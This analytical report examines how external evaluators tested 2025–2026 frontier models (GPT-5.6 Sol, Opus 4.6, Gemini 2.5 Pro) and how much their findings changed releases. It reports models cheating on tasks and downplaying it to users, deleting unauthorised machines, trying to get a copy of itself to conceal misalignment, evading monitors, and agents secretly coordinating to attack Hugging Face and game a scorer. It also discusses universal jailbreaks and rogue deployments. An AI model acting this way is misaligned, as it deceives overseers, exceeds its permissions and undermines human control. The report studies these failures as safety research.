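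METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This is reasonable, because full automation would be a very large step. But the scores came from OpenAI, and the past trend is a poor guide to whether a new model has departed from it.

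OpenAI thought the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Its own tests are consistent with this explanation. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. Serious behaviour of this kind was rare, but more common than with GPT-5.5.

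The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. That reassurance is limited, because OpenAI's incidents also included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

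### Using an inconclusive result on launch day

Someone deciding on a release only needs to know whether the time horizon is above the level at which they would decide differently. Estimates of 3, 5 and 8 hours differ a good deal, but they would lead to the same decision if they were all on the same side of that level.

The differences between Sol's estimates mattered more. In its forecast for OpenAI's models the previous November, METR had argued that even a horizon of 20 hours would not create the dangers it was considering. Its usual method put Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, but the confidence interval extended past 20, and the other two estimates were far higher. A company could not honestly cite the 11.3-hour estimate as proof that Sol was safe, or the 270-hour estimate as proof that it was dangerous.

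A company can respond to a result like this in several sensible ways, and it can combine them. It can rely on other evidence, as METR did. It can apply the protections that the worse estimate would call for, if it has them ready. It can also delay the launch while the evaluator closes the loopholes in the tests, rewrites the instructions that seem to invite cheating, and runs the long tasks again. That might take a few weeks, and a model this persistent could find new loopholes.

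METR could not determine how long a task Sol could complete, but it had good evidence that Sol cheats when it gets stuck. OpenAI can also act on that evidence, as can users. OpenAI advised people who use Sol as a coding agent to supervise its work, particularly on long tasks, but it based this advice on its own findings and did not mention METR's there.

A limited preview is useful when an evaluator's result is inconclusive, because the company can start a release while the evaluator continues to work. OpenAI does not seem to have used the preview this way for the time horizon. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at general release, has the same summary of METR's work as the preview version. The summaries of work by SecureBio, Apollo and Irregular, a security company that tested Sol's hacking ability, are also unchanged.

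### SecureBio's tests before and during the preview

SecureBio tested Sol's biological knowledge with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol outscored every human expert on all four tests, and every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of them. The largest gain was on questions that only a handful of specialists can answer. Sol scored 68% on those, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

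Gains were smaller on practical computing tasks. The railfree version set a record on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, although its method would have been inconvenient for a real attacker. The launch candidate refused the task. SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's judgment was still limited.

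OpenAI was already treating Sol as High capability in biology, so these results gave it little reason to change the launch and mostly confirmed that the safeguards had to work.

SecureBio tested those safeguards after the preview opened, using a set of safe and high-risk biological prompts. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April, but it could draw no clear conclusion about refusals in real use because OpenAI had switched off the filters. The preview let it test Sol in a form closer to the one users would get.

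OpenAI's own figures show a similar pattern. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol gave slightly fewer safe responses to severe biological requests (94.3%, down from 95.8%) and was much less likely to refuse harmless ones. But OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological material in its test set, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's 66%. OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about which questions are dangerous. OpenAI also says it worries less about a single bad answer than about repeated help over many steps, so it might accept some answers that SecureBio would count as failures.

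It is unclear whether OpenAI received this result before 9 July. Its biological monitoring figures were the same at general release as at the preview, and OpenAI did not mention the 66%. If the result arrived in time, there is no public sign that it changed anything.

### What changed in 13 days

The clearest additions at general release came from AISI, whose results were missing from the preview card.

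| | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside results on the model | SecureBio, Irregular, METR, Apollo | The same, plus AISI on hacking, sabotage and monitoring |
| Outside attacks on the safeguards | Mentioned without results | Four private groups and several rounds by AISI |
| OpenAI's judgment of the safeguards | Sufficient "for the preview period" | Sufficient for general availability |
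| Safe responses by Sol to severe biological requests | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Dangerous hacking material caught in OpenAI's test | 81.6% | 80.6% |

AISI's hacking results were more worrying than Irregular's. Irregular had found Sol about as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the network was simpler than a real one. Still, AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

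AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. On hacking tasks, it saw Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5, so the record rate that METR found may depend partly on METR's tasks and prompts. But when AISI asked Sol for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks, it sometimes took more elaborate steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. Sol often played down the cheating to the user while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors still worked well when they could read that reasoning, but were much less reliable when they saw only the model's actions.

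Jailbreaks were the findings that most clearly led to changes. Four private organisations began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, 23 days before the preview and 36 days before general release. They worked for more than a month, so some of their testing must have taken place during the preview. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair, much as they had with ChatGPT Agent. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar attacks.

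In July, OpenAI also described a more cautious approach to hacking. It said Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Individuals in its programme for vetted security researchers had to turn on stronger account protection to keep access to its best hacking models. OpenAI did not say when it tightened the filters or whether AISI's attacks were the reason, but the timing suggests the attacks played a part.

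The model probably didn't change between the two releases. Nextgov asked OpenAI whether it had, but got no answer before publishing *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). However, METR had already tested what OpenAI called the final checkpoint, and Sol's published refusal scores were identical at both releases. The thirteen days between them, which included the Independence Day holiday, would also have been very little time to retrain a model and test it again.

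CAISI's contribution is the hardest to judge because outsiders cannot see its results. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. The GPT-5.5 system card had a section on CAISI's hacking tests, but OpenAI published no such section for GPT-5.6. Because the government asked for the preview, CAISI's results may have mattered more to the release date than anyone else's.

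### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The preview took place under rules still being written. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order's opening lines reject "overly burdensome regulation", and it disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

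Instead, the order set up a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests and a threshold, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and its developer is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

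The order's review period of up to 30 days ends at the release to trusted partners, which comes before general release. If the government had used the full 30 days for GPT-5.6, OpenAI would have had to hand over the model by 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order, to open the preview on 26 June. Officials had seen Sol's abilities in advance, but CAISI was still testing the model while the partners were using it. Under the order's sequence, the government could raise a problem before anyone else outside the company had access.

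The agencies finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The framework's tests cover only hacking, so SecureBio's findings on biology and METR's on cheating would fall outside them. The order also gives private evaluators no access of their own.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the secrecy of the process. The threshold is classified, so the public has no definition of a covered model. The director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The criteria for trusted partners are not public. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that the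 government publish its criteria for partners.

Some of this could reasonably stay secret, because detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to the criteria for partners, and research centres with security clearance could review classified tests without publishing them. Liu accepts that another assessor would need time and resources but considers this manageable. But if the assessor's check has to fit inside the same 30 days, either the government's testers will have less time to test or the developer will have less time to respond.

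### American agencies first

A September 2026 request would have US agencies test new models before AISI does. If the two governments have to take turns, AISI's access depends on how early the developer hands over the model. A company that does so 35 days before the first outside release, and gives US agencies the full 30 days, leaves AISI with 5. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, but a strict rule that US agencies go first would not allow parallel testing.

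It is hard to tell how much access AISI has lost because of the request. The request may not explain why AISI took no part in testing Mythos 5.1, and AISI was testing Anthropic's models again by November. For GPT-5.6, AISI supplied the most detailed public evidence on hacking and found jailbreaks that OpenAI then blocked, while CAISI's results stayed private. If AISI had started only after CAISI finished, some of those jailbreaks would probably still have worked on 9 July.

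OpenAI's next big release, GPT-6 Astra, came on 3 September, about a month after the agencies completed the framework. OpenAI had spent 27 days working on safeguards, almost as long as the government's window, but the company's own evidence had prompted that work. It is unclear how much outside testing shaped that release or the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether a preview gives late findings a second chance

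If a preview lasts *P* days, a finding that arrives *L* days before it opens reaches the developer *L* + *P* days before general release. A repair and a retest both fit if

*L* + *P* ≥ *R* + *T*′.

For a finding that arrived on the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened, *L* was zero and *P* was 13. That is enough time to fix and retest most filters, but not to add major new safeguards or retrain the model. This is consistent with what OpenAI seems to have done, which was to change its protections but not the model.

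Extra days help only if the company makes a real decision at the end of them. OpenAI made two separate judgments, first that its safeguards were good enough for a few vetted partners and then that they were good enough for everyone. The first could reasonably be more lenient, because OpenAI knew who the partners were and they had little reason to misuse the model. For the same reason, a preview reveals little about how real attackers will behave. OpenAI wanted to learn from its partners whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work, so it still needed outsiders to attack the safeguards.

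A preview also doesn't reduce risks that arise inside the company, and it slightly increases the risk of theft or misuse through a partner's account. If an evaluator finds during a preview that the model is dangerous even in trusted hands, the preview started too soon.

AISI's last warning was the best test of whether a finding could extend the preview. OpenAI wants an attacker to need "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak, but AISI often found them within hours. AISI again had access that a real attacker would lack, so a real attacker would need longer. OpenAI could also argue that every model has some jailbreaks, that it would keep patching them after launch, and that defenders needed the model too. Even so, AISI expected more attacks of the same kind, and OpenAI released the model close to the date Altman had hoped for.

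A longer preview might have shown whether the attacks were becoming harder to find. OpenAI could have said at the start that it would extend the preview until, for example, AISI had gone a week without finding a new universal jailbreak. A finding made on the last day could then have delayed general release.

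## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's risk reports, examined after release

AISI's last jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI while the company could still have extended the preview. But AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro, and METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, only after those models were public. Their findings could therefore change only how each company ran its model, what it wrote about it, or what it did with the next one.

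### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British lawmakers

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published nothing about safety tests that day. The campaign group PauseAI has compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no model card (Google's term for a system card) because the company considered the release experimental. On 9 April Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about AISI's part in the testing, though a spokesperson mentioned internal pre-release tests. Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller 17-page document on 28 April, according to Howays (2025).

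In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. TIME quotes their complaint that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". They also objected that Google had not told reporters whether governments were involved. One signatory, Baroness Kidron, wanted the public to know the timeline of the tests and who carried them out, according to PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

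Google replied that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts, including Apollo. But it gave AISI the model only after 25 March, as *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports, citing TIME. Apollo probably tested Gemini 2.5 Pro late too. It did so only after comparing the early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint with other companies' models, and that comparison seems to have happened around the end of April.

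The "experimental" label gives Google a partial defence. If the first users were in effect testers, AISI's findings could still have shaped the finished version, much as outside attacks during the GPT-5.6 preview shaped OpenAI's safeguards. But OpenAI's preview began with about 20 approved partners, while Google's release was open to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse the model. Google could also have answered Fortune's question in April despite the label.

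Governments now usually get models earlier. By August 2026, both AISI and the US government had access to frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Google and three other developers also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. Neither development shows how many days outsiders get with a new Gemini model before launch, which Kidron had asked about.

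### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Anthropic planned for outside review of its risk reports to come late. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared with METR's review 159 days after Opus 4 launched.

The next round was faster. On 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a draft of the model's sabotage risk report. METR asked about more than two dozen points and returned a draft review on 25 February, 20 days after the launch. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR published its reviews of both versions on 12 March.

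By sabotage, Anthropic means actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors or quietly doing bad work on safety research. Its general argument had four parts:

- Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own.
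- The alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
- The model's limited abilities, together with Anthropic's monitoring, made ambitious harm very difficult.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over the third of the four parts, which it was uncertain about. It agreed, or mostly agreed, with the other three.

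METR's concern was evaluation awareness, which had already led Apollo not to assess Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised them. METR had also found bad behaviour that the alignment assessment missed. While measuring the model's time horizon, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods differed between the two models. The assessment may therefore have missed other kinds of misbehaviour too, although cheating on a software task is very different from sabotage.

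METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, and its tests of whether the model could hide its reasoning did not use strong elicitation such as RL or fine-tuning. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5, with its written reasoning switched off, could sometimes evade a monitor competently, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6.

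METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. A reviewer with the same documents on 4 February would have had to rely more on the alignment assessment, the part METR trusted least. So METR's agreement in March is weaker support for the release decision than it first appears.

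### How the report changed in three weeks

METR's first review listed eight significant issues, meaning problems that add real uncertainty to a claim but do not overturn the report's conclusion. After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped two of them, along with six minor issues and one that the two sides had largely settled in private.

The first significant issue that METR dropped was about where bad goals might come from. Anthropic had focused mostly on reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that bad goals could also arise in pretraining or when a model learns from example answers. The second was that Anthropic had not clearly stated, ideally in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revision, METR moved from mostly agreeing with the first part of Anthropic's argument to agreeing with it. In its review of the March version, METR kept both of its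 major objections and remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

One would expect this pattern from three weeks' work. Anthropic could clarify an argument or add a missing result in that time. Finding out how evaluation awareness affects the model would have required new experiments, which would probably have taken longer.

Some of the most useful exchanges concerned facts that Anthropic had left out of the report. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its RL environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that people had checked these and found they looked no worse than the rest. METR then downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

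Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

### The survey behind the claim about automated research

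METR then reviewed another section of Anthropic's case, from its general risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. This review took longer. Anthropic sent supporting material on 6 March, and METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. The review was published on 8 May, 92 days after Opus 4.6 launched. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

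METR's criticism centred on the same 16-person survey. Anthropic had asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

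The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of protection, and it labelled the key table with capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up by direct message with the five people who at first gave a higher answer, but not with those whose answers implied low risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that nothing in Anthropic's summaries of these conversations pointed to strong pressure, but METR saw only the summaries.

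Anthropic wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never directly gave the lower answer. METR called the statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also thought Anthropic was ruling out the wrong thing. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction while AI did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Showing that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

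Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The later date made even more difference here than in the sabotage review, since it probably reversed METR's answer.

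### The August report and METR's autumn reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the models it had on 15 July. These included Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

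On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal whether the risk was higher. Some examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

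The two judgments are compatible because the risk is low if a model can't cause a catastrophe, even when nobody can show that the model is well aligned. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and it would have to be replaced by better evidence on alignment and monitoring, where METR found the report weak. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

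METR had much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

| Models under review | Subject | METR's review published | Days since release or coverage date |
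| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage | 28 October 2025 | 159 (from the release of Opus 4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | 12 March 2026 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research | 8 May 2026 | 92 |
| Models of 15 July 2026 | Misalignment | 20 October 2026 | 97 |
| Models of 15 July 2026 | Automated research | 5 November 2026 | 113 |

METR reviewed one section at a time, and some sections fell outside its expertise. In spring it did not examine what Anthropic had written about chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web considers the August report's most serious disclosure to be that Anthropic had not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

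### What the reviews changed

The changes to the text are the easiest to document. Anthropic revised the sabotage report within a week of receiving METR's draft, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey. These corrections did not change Opus 4.6, but they were useful because outsiders rely on the documents and a false summary of a survey can mislead them.

There is less evidence of changed practice, and the clearest example is Anthropic's control over what the reviews publish. In the spring Anthropic could veto publication, and METR said it wanted to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review. For the November review, METR mentions only Anthropic's right to redact and METR's right to disclose any redactions. That helps future readers, although Anthropic heavily redacted METR's companion study of how much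 AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR had also recommended in March that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the coding agent its staff use, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long appendix on internal monitoring, but a fuller description does not by itself mean that Anthropic monitors more activity, and METR judged the monitoring unfavourably in October.

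Incidents seem to have changed practice faster than reviews did. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discussed this and another incident, described changes the company had made over the previous month, and set out a plan for an independent review with METR. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing RL training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. AISI's finding also came from outside, but it concerned something a model had done, which is harder to dismiss than a criticism of an argument.

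Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research between the two risk reports. By September it was judging Opus 5.5 partly by whether AI had doubled the company's pace of development. This partly addresses METR's criticism in the spring that a threshold of full automation would miss a dramatic speed-up. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic also had its own reason to change the threshold, because Opus 4.6 was already too capable for the company's benchmarks. There is no public sign that any of these reviews delayed a later release.

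### Late for one model, early for the next

The best defence of late reviews is that AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding that comes too late for one model is early for the next. If the next release comes *G* days after the last one, and the finding arrives *d* days after the last one, the lead time for the next model is

*L* = *G* − *d*.

Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6's successor had come after the same interval, Anthropic would have had 53 days before that release to act on METR's draft on sabotage, which was sent on day 20. It would have had 25 days to act on the list of disagreements about automated research, sent on day 48, and five days to act on the full draft, sent on day 68. Anthropic could have rewritten a survey in any of these periods, but only the first would have left much time for new training and a retest.

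The calculation is too generous for risks that arise inside the company. METR's forecast for OpenAI allowed for 60 days of internal use before a release. On that assumption, with a gap of 73 days, staff would start using the successor on day 13, a week before METR sent its first draft.

To be useful for the next model, a finding also has to concern something the two models share. METR's criticism of the survey applies to any model that Anthropic assesses in the same way, and METR's doubts about artificial scenarios probably matter more as models get better at recognising them. How often Opus 4.6 cheats is a less reliable guide to how its successor will behave.

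METR's reassurance about Opus 4.6 hardly applies to a new model. METR agreed with both reports partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without serious trouble, a record that a new model lacks on its launch day. If Anthropic gave METR an equally weak report before the next launch, METR might well disagree with its conclusion.

Anthropic listed the conditions under which its sabotage assessment would also hold for near-future models. METR mostly accepted the list but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because Anthropic could not count on that developer having equally good safeguards. Anthropic had included this condition in its 2025 report but left it out in 2026. METR raised the omission in February and was still raising it after the March revision.

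Anthropic had longer to address METR's main objection. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic investigate how evaluation awareness affects its alignment assessment. This was about eight months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with several other releases in between. In August, Anthropic listed among the limitations of its report the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than it believed. But according to cheema, the Fable 5.2 system card in November still gave little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness affected the assessment.

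The reason may be that the problem is very hard. Lack of time does not explain this well. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Late reviews would be more useful if Anthropic responded to each of METR's unresolved issues in the next model's system card, even if it sometimes had to say that it still didn't know.

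The November review was well timed to influence a later model. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic would have seen this view earlier, when checking the text for confidential information. If the July models had crossed that threshold, a more capable successor presumably had too. Anthropic decided that Fable 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and released it.

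## Models already in use inside the company, and evaluators who work there

Anthropic's staff had presumably been using Fable 5.2 for some time before its release in November 2026. For risks that arise inside a company, the start of internal use matters more than the launch date. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

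### The Hugging Face incident

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how an automated scorer worked in order to cheat it.

The incident overlapped with the release of GPT-5.6 but came too late to affect the decision. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June and released the models to everyone on 9 July. The agents began communicating on the main message board on the evening of 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI also asked the investigators to cover related activity going back to 26 June, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed that activity by 9 July. The danger from the unreleased model came from OpenAI's own use of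 it, so there was no public launch to delay.

In late June, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol cheated, because OpenAI's monitoring would presumably catch anything worse. Two weeks later, agents communicated without permission for several days. This weakens that reassurance, whether or not the monitoring had flagged them.

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They had planned to stay for two days, from 29 to 31 July, but spent six days there in all. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August for questions about how it had compiled the data, and on 15 and 16 August, when it supplied a more complete set of transcripts. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and from more than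 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Without the extra visits, the investigators would have written their report from data they knew to be incomplete. Evaluators who test a model in the week before launch can rarely go back to test what they missed.

OpenAI's next big release was GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. METR published its findings eight days earlier, on 26 August, but the investigators had already given OpenAI a first report by 5 August and a second by 15 August, at least 29 and 19 days before the launch. That was enough time to tighten monitoring or secure a research environment, and OpenAI did both in August. It is unclear how much the investigators contributed to these changes, since OpenAI was also conducting its own investigation.

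The investigation's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. So when OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra on 1 September, the investigation provided no outside judgment on whether the company had fixed what went wrong in July.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the published report, while the private report had more than 100. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the published report.

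METR also admits that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But any evaluator who works inside a company by invitation has a similar reason to soften its criticism.

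### Why testing before launch comes too late

METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public deployment, and it made the same point about GPT-5 months later. A test just before launch comes too late to prevent staff from misusing a model, or the model from acting against the company's wishes, in the preceding weeks or months.

Apollo Research returned to the argument after the Hugging Face incident, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also worries that, long before any launch, a misaligned model could secretly set up copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor.

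Many of these risks depend on the company as much as on the model. Apollo's examples are whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond when it flags something. An evaluator with only API access to the model cannot check either of these. The model may also recognize that it is being evaluated and behave differently when staff give it real work.

Apollo's claim about the incident is most convincing for the unreleased model. METR had tested the final checkpoint of Sol in June and seen it cheat, so the launch test did pick up the relevant tendency. But METR could not have learned from that test what would happen when OpenAI ran many agents side by side, some of them on impossible tasks. To predict that, someone would have had to look at how OpenAI was using its models.

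The delay is easy to estimate. Suppose staff start using a model *U* days before launch, and an outside finding arrives *L* days before launch. The finding then comes

*L* − *U*

days before internal use starts, and a negative number means that it comes afterwards. For GPT-5, *L* was 6. METR's later forecast for OpenAI allowed for 60 days of internal use, and with that figure for *U* the result is −54. OpenAI's staff would have been using the model for almost eight weeks when METR's preliminary results arrived.

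METR took 22 days to reach those results. To deliver them before internal use began, it would have had to start 82 days before launch instead of 28, and earlier still if OpenAI needed time to fix problems. The model might not have existed in any useful form by then. Internal use also has no single starting date, because staff move from one checkpoint to the next as training continues. To keep up, an evaluator has to follow the training or return regularly.

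Tests before launch are still useful for preventing misuse by the public. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon becomes far more dangerous once the public can use the model, so launch is the right deadline for testing that risk. The argument for testing before the company uses a model internally applies to theft, sabotage and AI that speeds up AI research.

It is less obvious that outsiders should do the earlier work. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could, but argues that recognising scheming takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist organisation can spread the cost of those skills over several developers. It adds that an outsider can examine secret details and publish only the conclusion, giving the public a reason to believe a claim that the company could not otherwise prove. Apollo has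 an interest in the answer because it wants to do this work itself. But its last point is strong, because better testing by a company's own staff does not give outsiders a reason to believe the results.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already tried assessing companies on a regular schedule instead of waiting for launches. Its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot published on 19 May 2026, covered February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies were using those models.

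METR placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to look for ways an untrustworthy model could escape the company's monitoring. Wiblin (2026) said in a programme for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was the first company to let an outsider stress-test its systems in this way.

METR concluded that agents inside all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It thought the agents would struggle to sustain or expand one. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything serious takes many steps and the models made obvious mistakes.

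Anthropic made some repairs very quickly, fixing one gap in its monitoring within a day of Rein finding it. Nobody had to retrain a model or postpone a launch, and Rein could tell the people responsible straight away. But he suspected another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained, and a vulnerability in the monitoring model itself looked harder to fix.

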